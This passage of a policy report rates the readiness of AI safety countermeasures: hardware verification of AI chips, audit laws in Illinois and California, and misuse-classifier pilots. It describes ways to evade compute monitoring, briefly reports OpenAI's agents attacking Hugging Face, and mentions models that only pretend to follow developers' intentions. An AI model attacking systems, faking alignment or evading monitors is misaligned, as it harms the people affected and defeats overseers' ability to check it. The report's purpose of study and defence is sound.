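| Hostile testing | People who want it to fail attack it and publish what they find | The developers check for faults they expected |
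| Cost estimate | A figure based on the prototype, including staff and any slowdown | A target |

On NASA's scale, this gate falls between TRL 5 and TRL 6. It also applies to countermeasures that aren't devices. The prototype of an incident-reporting law, for example, could be a dry run in which a regulator's staff process invented reports. As in a readiness assessment, the least mature part determines the result.

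### Ways to check what AI chips are doing

Chip-based verification means using hardware to check claims about how AI developers use their computers. It is a good test of the gate because researchers have assigned technology readiness levels (TRLs) to its parts.

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations on decimal numbers). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on companies to report such figures and have no independent technical way to check them. Rival governments would trust each other's figures even less. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, prominent people from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing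 AI development. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds such tools.

The simplest evidence is the billing records that cloud companies already keep, with details such as how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records don't cover companies that own their chips, and nobody combines the records from different providers.

In workload classification, software estimates whether a customer is training an AI model or doing something else. It relies on outside signs, such as power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are, so it doesn't need to see the customer's code.

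A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a random question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives after ten milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Several servers in different places can narrow down the position. The check relies on the key staying secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that supports international limits on AI, warns in the *Summary* of its verification research that current chips can't stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting the key and using it to fake a location.

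On-chip metering would count the chip's calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters, but engineers designed them for finding faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software. One proposed alternative would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip stops unless a regulator renews the allowance. The blocks would use up to 40,000 transistors each, or about 0.5 percent of the H100's 80 billion in total. Ansari suspects that 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against attackers who measure a block's power use or disturb its voltage.

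The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a secure processor that sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read everything entering or leaving the AI chip, and it blocks whatever breaks the rules. A sealed enclosure surrounds both chips. If its sensors detect tampering, it wipes the secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip, for example by blowing microscopic fuses. The rules are software, and changing them requires signatures from an agreed number of parties, such as several governments. To stop those parties from imposing ever harsher rules, owners could be allowed to return to a basic set that is permanently approved.

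### Twenty mechanisms in four bands

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms, a different set from the twenty inference mechanisms in *Beyond Training*, and maps each rating to a range of TRLs:

| Band | TRL | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | 8 | Provider records, physical inspection, export controls |
| Near-term | 4–6 | 7 | Location checks by software, chip registries, identity checks on cloud customers |
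| Requires R&D | 2–3 | 8 | On-chip metering, flexHEG, off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | 1 | 3 | Training runs that can start only if several parties sign |

The entries add up to 26 because six mechanisms appear in two bands. For example, a licence for large training runs is deployable if companies only have to file reports, but needs R&D if the chip has to enforce it. Ansari's descriptions split three more mechanisms this way, although the summary table lists each in only one band. Nearly half of the mechanisms therefore have no single readiness level.

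Ansari concludes that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are also the least mature. Four of the six core mechanisms in the proposed treaty system are in the "requires R&D" band: on-chip metering, flexHEG, off-switches and proof of training. In proof of training, a developer saves snapshots of a model during training so that an inspector can later replay a few stretches of the training and check that the results match the snapshots.

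The gap is narrower than this suggests. The other two core mechanisms are physical inspection, which Ansari rates as deployable, and controls on chipmaking equipment, some of which are already in force. Ansari also considers power monitoring and chip registries well suited to a treaty. Inspectors could therefore count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use fairly soon, but they couldn't yet confirm what the chips were calculating without seeing the owner's code and data.

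The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Chip companies and intelligence agencies may have made progress that they haven't published.

### One rating, two environments

A rating can depend heavily on the environment. Ansari puts workload classification in the top band for cooperative users but only in the near-term band for people who try to evade it. The evidence for the higher rating is that classifiers trained on data such as MIT's Supercloud dataset recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model.

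A customer could disguise training as ordinary scientific computing, or split it into smaller jobs. According to one analysis that Ansari cites, the developers of BLOOM, a language model that needed 5.8 × 10^23 operations to train, could in theory have hidden the work as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Classifiers also become less accurate when a customer spreads training across several cloud companies.

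Both of Ansari's ratings look too high. The near-term band starts at TRL 4, which requires components that work in a laboratory. For evasion, the laboratory test has to include someone trying to evade, and Ansari reports that nobody has tested this systematically, so TRL 3 would be easier to defend. The top band starts at TRL 7, which requires a prototype demonstrated in real operation. Accuracy on a research dataset doesn't meet that requirement, even if no user tries to evade.

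Scher and Thiergart (2024) are also doubtful in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the MIRI report behind the *Summary*. They assume that the evader is a government and expect it to be hard to classify a data centre's work from outside signs such as power use. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would let them learn what honest jobs look like in that data centre.

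### What happened to the flexHEG forecast

The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* gave a TRL to each mechanism that might be part of the design. The levels ranged from 2 to 6, and the goal was to bring every mechanism to at least 7. Many parts had to work together, including a radio system that senses when somebody opens the case, a tiny incendiary charge that destroys the chip, and batteries that keep the defences running while the chip is in transit. The memo predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, provided there was a consolidated research effort.

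That left 16 months. Another group had estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop mechanisms of this kind. The two forecasts don't strictly conflict, since a prototype takes less work than a finished product, but the memo's forecast allowed little time for setbacks.

A smaller project was already under way. Petrie and colleagues reported in the same month that a team was building a proof of concept from ordinary parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The prototype wasn't meant to meet all the security requirements. Petrie and colleagues expected the full research programme to take several years.

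In April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had manufactured the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. No report of a finished prototype seems to have appeared by autumn 2026. The memo's timetable depended on funders and teams answering its call to come forward, so on the public record, either the forecast was wrong or that condition was never met.

A more modest forecast, which Scher and Thiergart made in November 2024, is close to its deadline. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years, and could then add it to existing chips.

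### Recording now and checking later

Amodo and Lucid Computing, a start-up, are attaching monitoring equipment to existing servers. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, explains how such a system could let an inspector check a rival's data centre without learning its secrets:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic on the cables and compute a short fingerprint of each piece of data. The inspector receives only the fingerprints, and the owner keeps the data.
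2. Later, the inspector picks some fingerprints at random. The owner has to produce the matching data, and any alteration would change the fingerprint.
3. Computers in a sealed room at the data centre repeat the original calculation. At least three machines from different suppliers have to agree before they release a short answer, such as whether the owner used an approved model.

Random checks are effective because the inspector needs to catch only one violation. If one job in every 1,000 breaks the rules, then by the rule of three, 3,000 random checks would have only about a 5 percent chance of missing every violation. The checks cover only machines with taps, so they cannot detect forbidden jobs run in a secret data centre.

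A failed check also doesn't prove that anybody cheated. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and two machines can round numbers differently. Treating every mismatch as a treaty violation would soon make the agreement collapse, but the checks would deter nobody if the owner could blame any mismatch on a fault. Cankaya wants the parties to measure the usual rate of false alarms beforehand and agree on how to investigate mismatches.

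Amodo is building a pilot of this approach on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project focused on attacks. Lucid is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers that handle live work at a government-funded research institute and have 16 H100 chips in total. The system is meant to confirm where the chips are, how their owner uses them and which model is running.

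The institute's red team chooses how to attack without showing Lucid its plan in advance. Its methods include faking power readings, impersonating approved hardware and physical tampering. The two sides agree on publication rules before testing begins, and negative results must also be published. This is close to the gate's definition of hostile testing.

Lucid's targets are modest. One is to estimate computation from power use to within 10 percent. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error that large could hide the work of 10,000. Lucid says that its system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that scaling it up from two servers is an unsolved problem. The project is due to last 18 months and had published no results by autumn 2026.

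### How the designs measure up to the gate

| Requirement | Location checks by software | FlexHEG | Network taps and repeated calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Strong against ordinary smugglers, weak against states that can extract keys | Tampering by states | Rival states, though Cankaya calls this part of the draft under-developed |
| Working prototype | The H100 has suitable secure hardware | Partial proof of concept begun in 2024 | Pilot under construction |
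| Replication | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Hostile testing | Planned by Lucid | None reported | Not started |
| Cost | Under $1 million over several years to set up and run the servers | Unknown for a production version | Target of less than 10 percent of the price of the monitored hardware |

None of the three designs passes, so all three belong in the research stage. The replication row is the emptiest, although replication may become easier. Lucid's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a working data centre in Sunnyvale, California, if they promise to publish their findings. The offer doesn't guarantee that they will have AI chips to test.

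The costs are early estimates or targets. Ansari notes that published work on flexHEG hasn't addressed how much sending everything through a second processor would slow the AI chip. For a company running tens of thousands of chips, even a small slowdown could cost more than the extra hardware.

Lucid's testbed will look like a pilot because the equipment will run on live work at a real institution. This is a sensible way to test it, since 16 chips can do little harm if the system fails. But installing it in a real data centre shouldn't raise the system's maturity rating until the red team has reported.

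Lucid also cites a status report by Amodo on the whole field. According to the report, the algorithms have made significant progress, but most of the work needed to turn them into a deployed system, including physical security and proof that the taps are correctly installed, is "not on track". Both firms have a reason to stress the gaps, since they would benefit from more funding for this work. But Ansari, writing from a university, found the same lack of attack testing for flexHEG.

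### Why experts disagree about how long it will take

New features inside chips take a long time to spread. The 2024 estimate of 18 months to four years covers only development. The same group expected it to take another four years for enough of the world's AI chips to have the new features, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If work had started in April 2026, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and early 2034. By then, the AI systems to be monitored will have changed a great deal.

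Ansari adds a second deadline. Governments can impose features on chips fairly easily while a handful of companies make all the advanced ones, but that concentration may end between about 2032 and 2036. The slower timetable would miss the earlier date by about two years. Ansari's dates come from scenarios rather than measurements, so they are useful mainly as a warning that there isn't much time to spare.

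Harack, Trager and colleagues are more optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led from Oxford University. They find that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, even if rivals can spread training across small data centres and insist on military secrecy. They think focused work could produce off-chip monitoring devices in as little as several months. These devices can be simple enough for older factories to make, and both sides could inspect them or build them together.

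Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, are more cautious. They describe six separate ways to verify an agreement. Three use technology, and Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around all three until much more research is done. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. These could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose loyal staff. Scher and Thiergart likewise say that most of the approaches they examined need years of research, but that inspectors with physical access can often do the same job.

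The two camps overlap, since Aaron Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report and Miles Brundage helped write both the Oxford and RAND papers. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what they count as an AI agreement. Harack and colleagues consider some agreements verifiable today, including those to share knowledge about AI risks and to pool money or chips for a common project. They say that rules on what data centres compute, which chip-based verification is meant to check, can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort.

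Researchers still disagree about how hard it will be to combine familiar parts into a system that a hostile government can't beat. Harack and colleagues are encouraged because network equipment and digital fingerprints are mature technologies. Baker and colleagues are more cautious because many of the complete systems don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attack. SIKE is a reason to side with the cautious view for now, since it looked sound for years before somebody found the right attack. If the systems at Amodo and Lucid withstand capable attackers, the optimists' timetable will become more believable.

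The optimistic timetable also depends on governments wanting the system to work. Inspectors would need access to some of the most valuable buildings in the world. Harack and colleagues accept that without political will, AI computing will remain largely unverifiable.

### Location checks in Congress

Some American legislators already want to require location checks. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required location verification for exported advanced AI chips within 180 days of becoming law.

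A software check might be feasible on that timetable, because chips such as the H100 already contain suitable secure hardware. It could hinder ordinary smugglers, who are unlikely to have the equipment to extract a key from a chip. A law that relied on it to stop a foreign government would require a level of security that nobody has demonstrated. Ansari advises governments to fund research on mechanisms in the "requires R&D" and "speculative" bands before passing laws that depend on them, because unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility.

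## The policy debate stage, with independent audits as the example

As the location checks in Congress show, a bill is weak evidence that a countermeasure works. It doesn't even show that the idea is ready to become policy. Before an idea is ready, somebody has to work out who would do what, under which legal power, with what staff and money, and why this should reduce the harm.

### What makes an idea ready for policy

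The Federation of American Scientists' *Increasing the “Policy Readiness” of Ideas* starts from NASA's readiness levels and asks how advocates can prepare a policy proposal in a similar way. It lists twelve questions that a busy official may need to answer. They fall into five groups:

| Group | What an official needs to know | Example: audits of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | What is wrong, what causes it and why government should act | Companies assess their own models, and outsiders can't check the results |
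| Evidence | What past attempts and other places can teach, and how to measure progress | Whether audits in other industries changed what companies did |
| Instrument | What the options are, why one should work, who must approve it and which documents it needs | A state law, a federal rule or a voluntary pledge |
| Coalition | Who has criticised the idea, who supports it and how to explain it to the public | Developers, auditors and safety researchers |
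| Capacity | Whether the responsible agency can carry it out, and whether a pilot could test it first | Enough people who understand frontier models |

The question about causes can change the proposal. The Federation recommends Toyota's "five whys", in which an analyst keeps asking why until the answer is more than superficial. Suppose outsiders distrust a company's claim that its model can't help build a weapon. An auditor can help if the concern is that the company might be lying, but if nobody knows how to measure the ability, the auditor won't be able to check the claim either.

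Progress is difficult to measure because of Goodhart's law: when people treat a measure as a target, it stops being a good measure. The Federation gives the example of a police chief who reclassifies violent crimes to improve the statistics. Similarly, a government that judged its audit law by the number of clean reports would give companies a reason to look for lenient auditors.

The Federation's questions don't produce a score. Researchers have proposed a policy readiness level (PRL). *Developing readiness levels for risk assessment in green transition engineering projects* (Filipovic, Welo and Oehmen, 2024) traces it to a 2021 paper by Rowan and Casey, who put it alongside levels for technology and society. Filipovic and colleagues drew on the PRL for their own nine-level scale for law and regulation. At levels 1 to 3, a project team doesn't know that a new law is coming. At levels 4 to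 6, it knows about the law but not the details. At levels 7 to 9, it can estimate the law's effect, such as a 15 percent rise in the price of its product.

This scale is for companies planning environmental projects, and it rates how well a company understands the rules it will face. A company could score 9 on a badly written law, so the scale can't show whether a proposal should become law.

A more useful gate out of the policy debate stage has four requirements:

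- a named instrument, such as a section of a bill, instead of a call for "more oversight"
- a body with the staff, money and legal power to run it
- a draft that critics have reviewed, including people who would have to comply with it
- a test of feasibility, such as a dry run with a few volunteers

A good dry run of an audit would include planted faults. A willing developer could alter some of its records so that they break its own rules, then let two teams of auditors examine them separately. The share of faults each team found would show how much audits miss, and comparing the two reports would show how much the findings depend on the choice of auditor.

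### Why ready ideas wait

An idea can meet all four requirements and still make no progress for years. The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people involved in US health and transport policy. He described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem. In the second, specialists develop and criticise proposals, often long before anyone in power is interested. The third, the political stream, consists of elections, changes in public mood and pressure from organised groups.

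A proposal has its best chance when the three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster or a new government can open one, and it may close within months. Advocates who begin drafting only when the window opens are often too late.

How long an idea waits, or how suddenly it succeeds, is therefore not evidence of its readiness. Legislators in a hurry use whatever proposals are available, including unfinished ones. Kingdon's account also explains past events better than it predicts future ones, because a policy window is much easier to identify once a law has passed.

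### How much evidence should come first

Policymakers often get a chance to act before the evidence is complete. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that scientific understanding and systematic analysis should guide AI policy. It also argues that policy should produce more evidence, for example by encouraging companies to test models before release and by protecting outside researchers who look for faults. A rule based on a misunderstanding of the risk can be expensive, protect nobody and make later rules harder to pass.

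Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell had already set out the main objection to such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They agree that evidence is indispensable but warn that governments will neglect some risks if they demand too much of it before acting. New or hard-to-measure harms leave less evidence than familiar ones, and AI companies hold much of the information that researchers need. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries also abused calls for more evidence to delay regulation, although such a call can still be right in a particular case.

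Casper and colleagues recommend starting with rules that help people find and study the risks. Such rules need less evidence than a ban because one of their purposes is to produce the missing evidence. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. They differ mainly in whether they emphasize the danger of acting on a mistaken belief or the danger of waiting for evidence that companies have little reason to produce.

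The *International AI Safety Report*, written by an international group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave them unprepared for a sudden jump in AI abilities. One partial solution is to agree in advance which findings will trigger which safeguards, as companies do in their safety frameworks. A risk's move to a higher level of evidence could be one such trigger.

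The British academic David Collingridge described an older form of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, it is easy to change but nobody can foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads.

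Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions whose mistakes are easy to notice and correct, rather than try harder to predict. An audit requirement meets this standard fairly well, since a legislature can amend or repeal it without dismantling an industry. But its mistakes may be hard to notice. If auditors miss a serious fault, the public sees a clean report and may trust the company more than before.

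### Proposals for auditing frontier developers

In an audit, someone independent checks an organisation's practices against a standard. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposed three layers of audit: the company's management, the model before release and the products built on it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors who can only send questions to a model will miss too much, and that they should also be able to examine its inner workings and the records of how the company built it.

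*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable, and that much depends on how governments design the system around the audits.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the design of an audit system can matter. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. An auditor paid by the AI company it audits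 has the same incentive to please its client, but the size of the effect may not carry over because an AI audit has no single number to report.

"Audited" can describe anything from a short review of documents to permanent inspection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 is a time-limited audit with limited access, similar to the outside testing that developers already commission. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and is meant to be strong enough to support a treaty. The levels describe how much confidence an audit would justify, so an assessor still has to judge separately whether anyone can carry it out.

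### Illinois makes audits compulsory

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill, SB 315, made no progress between April 2025 and May 2026. Senators then filed four amendments between 11 and 21 May and passed the bill 52 to 5 on 21 May. The House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. This looks like one of Kingdon's windows, and it opened before the best-known AI incident of the year. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the week after the governor signed the law.

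*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a state law covering developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. From 2028, each must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor every year. The paper notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of whether a company has complied with its duties under the act's framework section, and an assessment of its internal controls. This is narrower than the safety audit of models described in the Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. Suppose a company promises to test how much every model helps with biological weapons and to add filters if the score passes 80.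 The auditor has to check that the company ran the tests and added any filters it promised. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 80 is too high or whether the filters work, although the company must explain in its framework how it uses outsiders to assess such things.

The auditor's report must describe any important deviations, the methods used and any conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days, but may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details from the report. According to Levi and colleagues, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue.

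The law also requires the state's emergency management agency to report every year from 2029 and allows it to recommend changes to the law, a provision Collingridge might have liked.

### California sets rules for auditors

On 9 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two bills that CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits, though neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

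The original version of SB 813 gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that an approved private organisation had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). A later version, described in a California Assembly analysis, created a state commission to write both minimum standards and more demanding ones. The final law has neither the immunity nor the commission.

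The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". These organizations can charge market rates, but their fees can't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to an identified standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case. A California Senate press release calls this approach a "voluntary flexible framework".

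The companion law covers individual auditors as well as firms. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that California must set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which unregistered people can't sell or conduct audits of compliance with state law. An earlier version barred auditors, for 12 months after auditing a company, from taking a job there. The final version bans them from seeking or accepting a job with a company while they are auditing it, and relies on a general rule against interests that would impair their independence.

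The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill. Estimates like this are a basic test of capacity, and legislators need them before they vote.

### Pledges, an accord and the first embedded team

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments.

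The accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that it names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to meet and develop standards themselves. As the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," according to a passage quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) from The Western Journal, a conservative outlet. The accord therefore defines its policy instrument only loosely and assigns nobody to enforce it.

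Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

A more independent arrangement followed on 15 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR researchers office space, company computers and access to internal tools comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally protected communications and details of model architecture. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's consent, though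 Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks those cuts were justified.

METR is the only organisation with this much access. In the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, groups such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio carry out limited reviews and need approval before they publish. Groups in the middle tier get more information and don't need approval.

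Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company considers the comparison imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners have state authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Progress at OpenAI is harder to judge. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. The company said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would give details within weeks. Whoever is right about the dismissals, auditors depend on employees who feel safe talking to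 them. Illinois bans retaliation against staff who report violations of its law.

### Has the law run ahead of the method?

During the Illinois debate, the technology trade group CCIA argued that no credible system of independent AI auditing existed yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). CCIA represents companies that would prefer fewer obligations, but its objection deserves an answer. An audit needs a standard to measure the company against, qualified auditors, and access to the facts.

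Standards are the weakest of these. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have standards for checking records and controls, but Ziosi and colleagues found that most standards for managing AI risk date from before frontier AI and deal with systems built for narrow purposes. The researchers divide the unsolved problems into three kinds: scientists don't agree on the answer, AI safety practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to do what everyone agrees they should. Auditors can readily check whether a company follows an agreed practice, but they can't settle a scientific dispute about how to measure a dangerous ability. A standard that treated the dispute as settled would make the audit look more certain than it was.

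Few people are qualified to do these audits. CNBC describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, with no settled source of funding. The six METR researchers are at only one of the companies that Illinois will cover. Large accounting and consulting firms could supply more staff, but they may also sell other services to AI companies or build products with them. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, but the law's definitions don't specify whether a joint business group counts.

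Illinois also lets the developer choose and pay the auditor. It bans fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who wants the same client next year still has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment suggests a stronger rule, in which the state assigns the auditors and pays them from a fund that all developers pay into. Illinois already plans to charge developers fees to administer the law, so it would have a way to collect the money.

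Access looks better on paper. Auditors in Illinois will be entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require them to read documents on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect valuable secrets but make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's conclusions. METR's access seems at least as deep, but it depends on an agreement with one company.

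Illinois also can't count on California's criteria for approving organisations or register of auditors to help it identify good auditors for its first round of audits. The criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, and the register may open a year later.

### Separate ratings for policy and technique

Whether the law is premature depends on what the auditor has to establish. The technical ratings below are judgements based on the public record, and another assessor could defend a rating one level higher or lower.

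| What the audit must establish | Policy readiness | Technical readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the company followed its own framework | Named instrument and reviewed draft in Illinois; capacity unproven and no dry run | TRL 5 |
| Whether its assessment of a model's risks is sound | Voluntary pledges, with no agreed rules on access or funding | TRL 6 |
| Whether its claims are true even if the company or the model is hiding something | Academic proposals | TRL 2–3 |

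Checking whether a company followed its framework is rated TRL 5. The methods, such as sampling records and interviewing managers, work in other industries, but nobody has yet done a full audit to the Illinois requirements. This is probably the easiest of the three tasks, and its rating could rise quickly.

Judging a risk assessment is harder, but auditors have had more practice at it. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports before October, which amounts to a prototype working in a real company. TRL 6 is the safer rating because nobody has measured how often such reviews miss a serious problem, and the company was cooperating. By setting alone, the reviews would qualify for TRL 7.

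Audits that can withstand deception are still at the research stage. Anthropic wants its evaluators to detect when a model is only pretending to follow its developer's intentions, but this goal doesn't show that it has a tested method for doing so.

Illinois therefore passed its law with two of the gate's four requirements clearly met. Doing so is easier to justify for an audit requirement than for a ban, because the audits will produce information and the first are more than a year away. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. If one developer agreed to a trial with planted faults and published the results in 2027, legislators would learn how much the audits miss before the public starts relying on them.

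## Pilot and early adoption, with misuse classifiers as the example

A trial audit with planted faults would be a pilot. Some of the best-documented pilots in AI safety involve misuse classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, and misuse classifiers look for attempts to get help with weapons or cyberattacks. Input classifiers check the user's requests, and output classifiers check the model's answers.

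### What a laboratory can't show

In the laboratory, researchers test a filter on requests they have collected or written themselves. Real users send half-finished sentences, whole textbooks and questions in languages the researchers never considered. A pilot shows how often the filter wrongly blocks these users and how much it costs to run on real traffic.

A pilot also shows how people react to the filter. A chemist whose harmless questions keep getting blocked may switch to a competitor's model, and so may someone who wants to make a weapon. If the would-be weapon maker leaves, the pilot would record fewer harmful requests even though the danger had only moved elsewhere. Inside the company, engineers may exempt an important customer who complains.

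Somebody also has to respond to the alerts. A laboratory test ends when the filter flags a request, but in real use a person may have to read the conversation and decide whether to close the account or call the police. Even an accurate filter may not prevent much harm if an alert arrives on Friday night and nobody reads it until Monday.

### The gates into and out of a pilot

A countermeasure should meet the criteria for leaving the research stage before a pilot begins. The organisers need to limit the trial, for example to 5 percent of users, and name someone with the authority to stop it. They should also write down beforehand what would count as success and what would end the trial early, much as drug researchers name their main outcome in advance. Otherwise, a team that has spent a year on a filter will be tempted to accept whatever false-alarm rate it gets.

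The criteria for a one-month pilot of a misuse filter might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Measure | Success | Stop early |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests blocked | Below 0.1% | Above 1% on any day |
| Planted harmful requests caught | At least 475 of 500 | Fewer than 80 of the first 100 |
| Added computing cost | Below 5% | Above 25% |
| Response to serious alerts | Nine in ten read within an hour | Any alert unread after a day |
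| Workarounds | Red team finds none that works on most questions | A working method appears in public |

The organisers plant harmful requests because real ones are too rare to show how often the filter misses them. If the pilot received ten real ones and the filter caught them all, the filter could still be missing up to about a quarter of such requests, at 95 percent confidence.

To reach early adoption, a countermeasure has to keep running without special support from the people who developed it. The gate has four requirements:

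- The pilot met the success criteria that the organisers set beforehand.
- Someone other than the developer has checked the results.
- Ordinary staff run the countermeasure, and the organisation pays for it from its normal budget.
- A named person has to retest it when the model or the attacks change.

### Five hundred false alarms for each true one

Suppose a filter catches 95 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flags only 0.5 percent of ordinary ones. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, ten million requests produce these results:

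| Type of request | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Ordinary | 9,999,900 | About 50,000 |

That is about 500 false alarms for each true one. If the ten million requests arrive in a month and a reviewer spends two minutes on each alert, the company needs about ten full-time reviewers to find 95 harmful requests.

Catching more of the harmful requests barely reduces the number of false alarms per request caught. A filter that caught all 100 would still raise 500 false alarms for each one. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 0.5 to 0.05 percent would lower that to about 53.

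A second, more careful check can help even more. If it removes 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps 95 percent of the true ones, about 500 false alarms and 90 true ones remain, or between five and six false alarms for each true one. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and both may wrongly flag a homework question about nerve agents.

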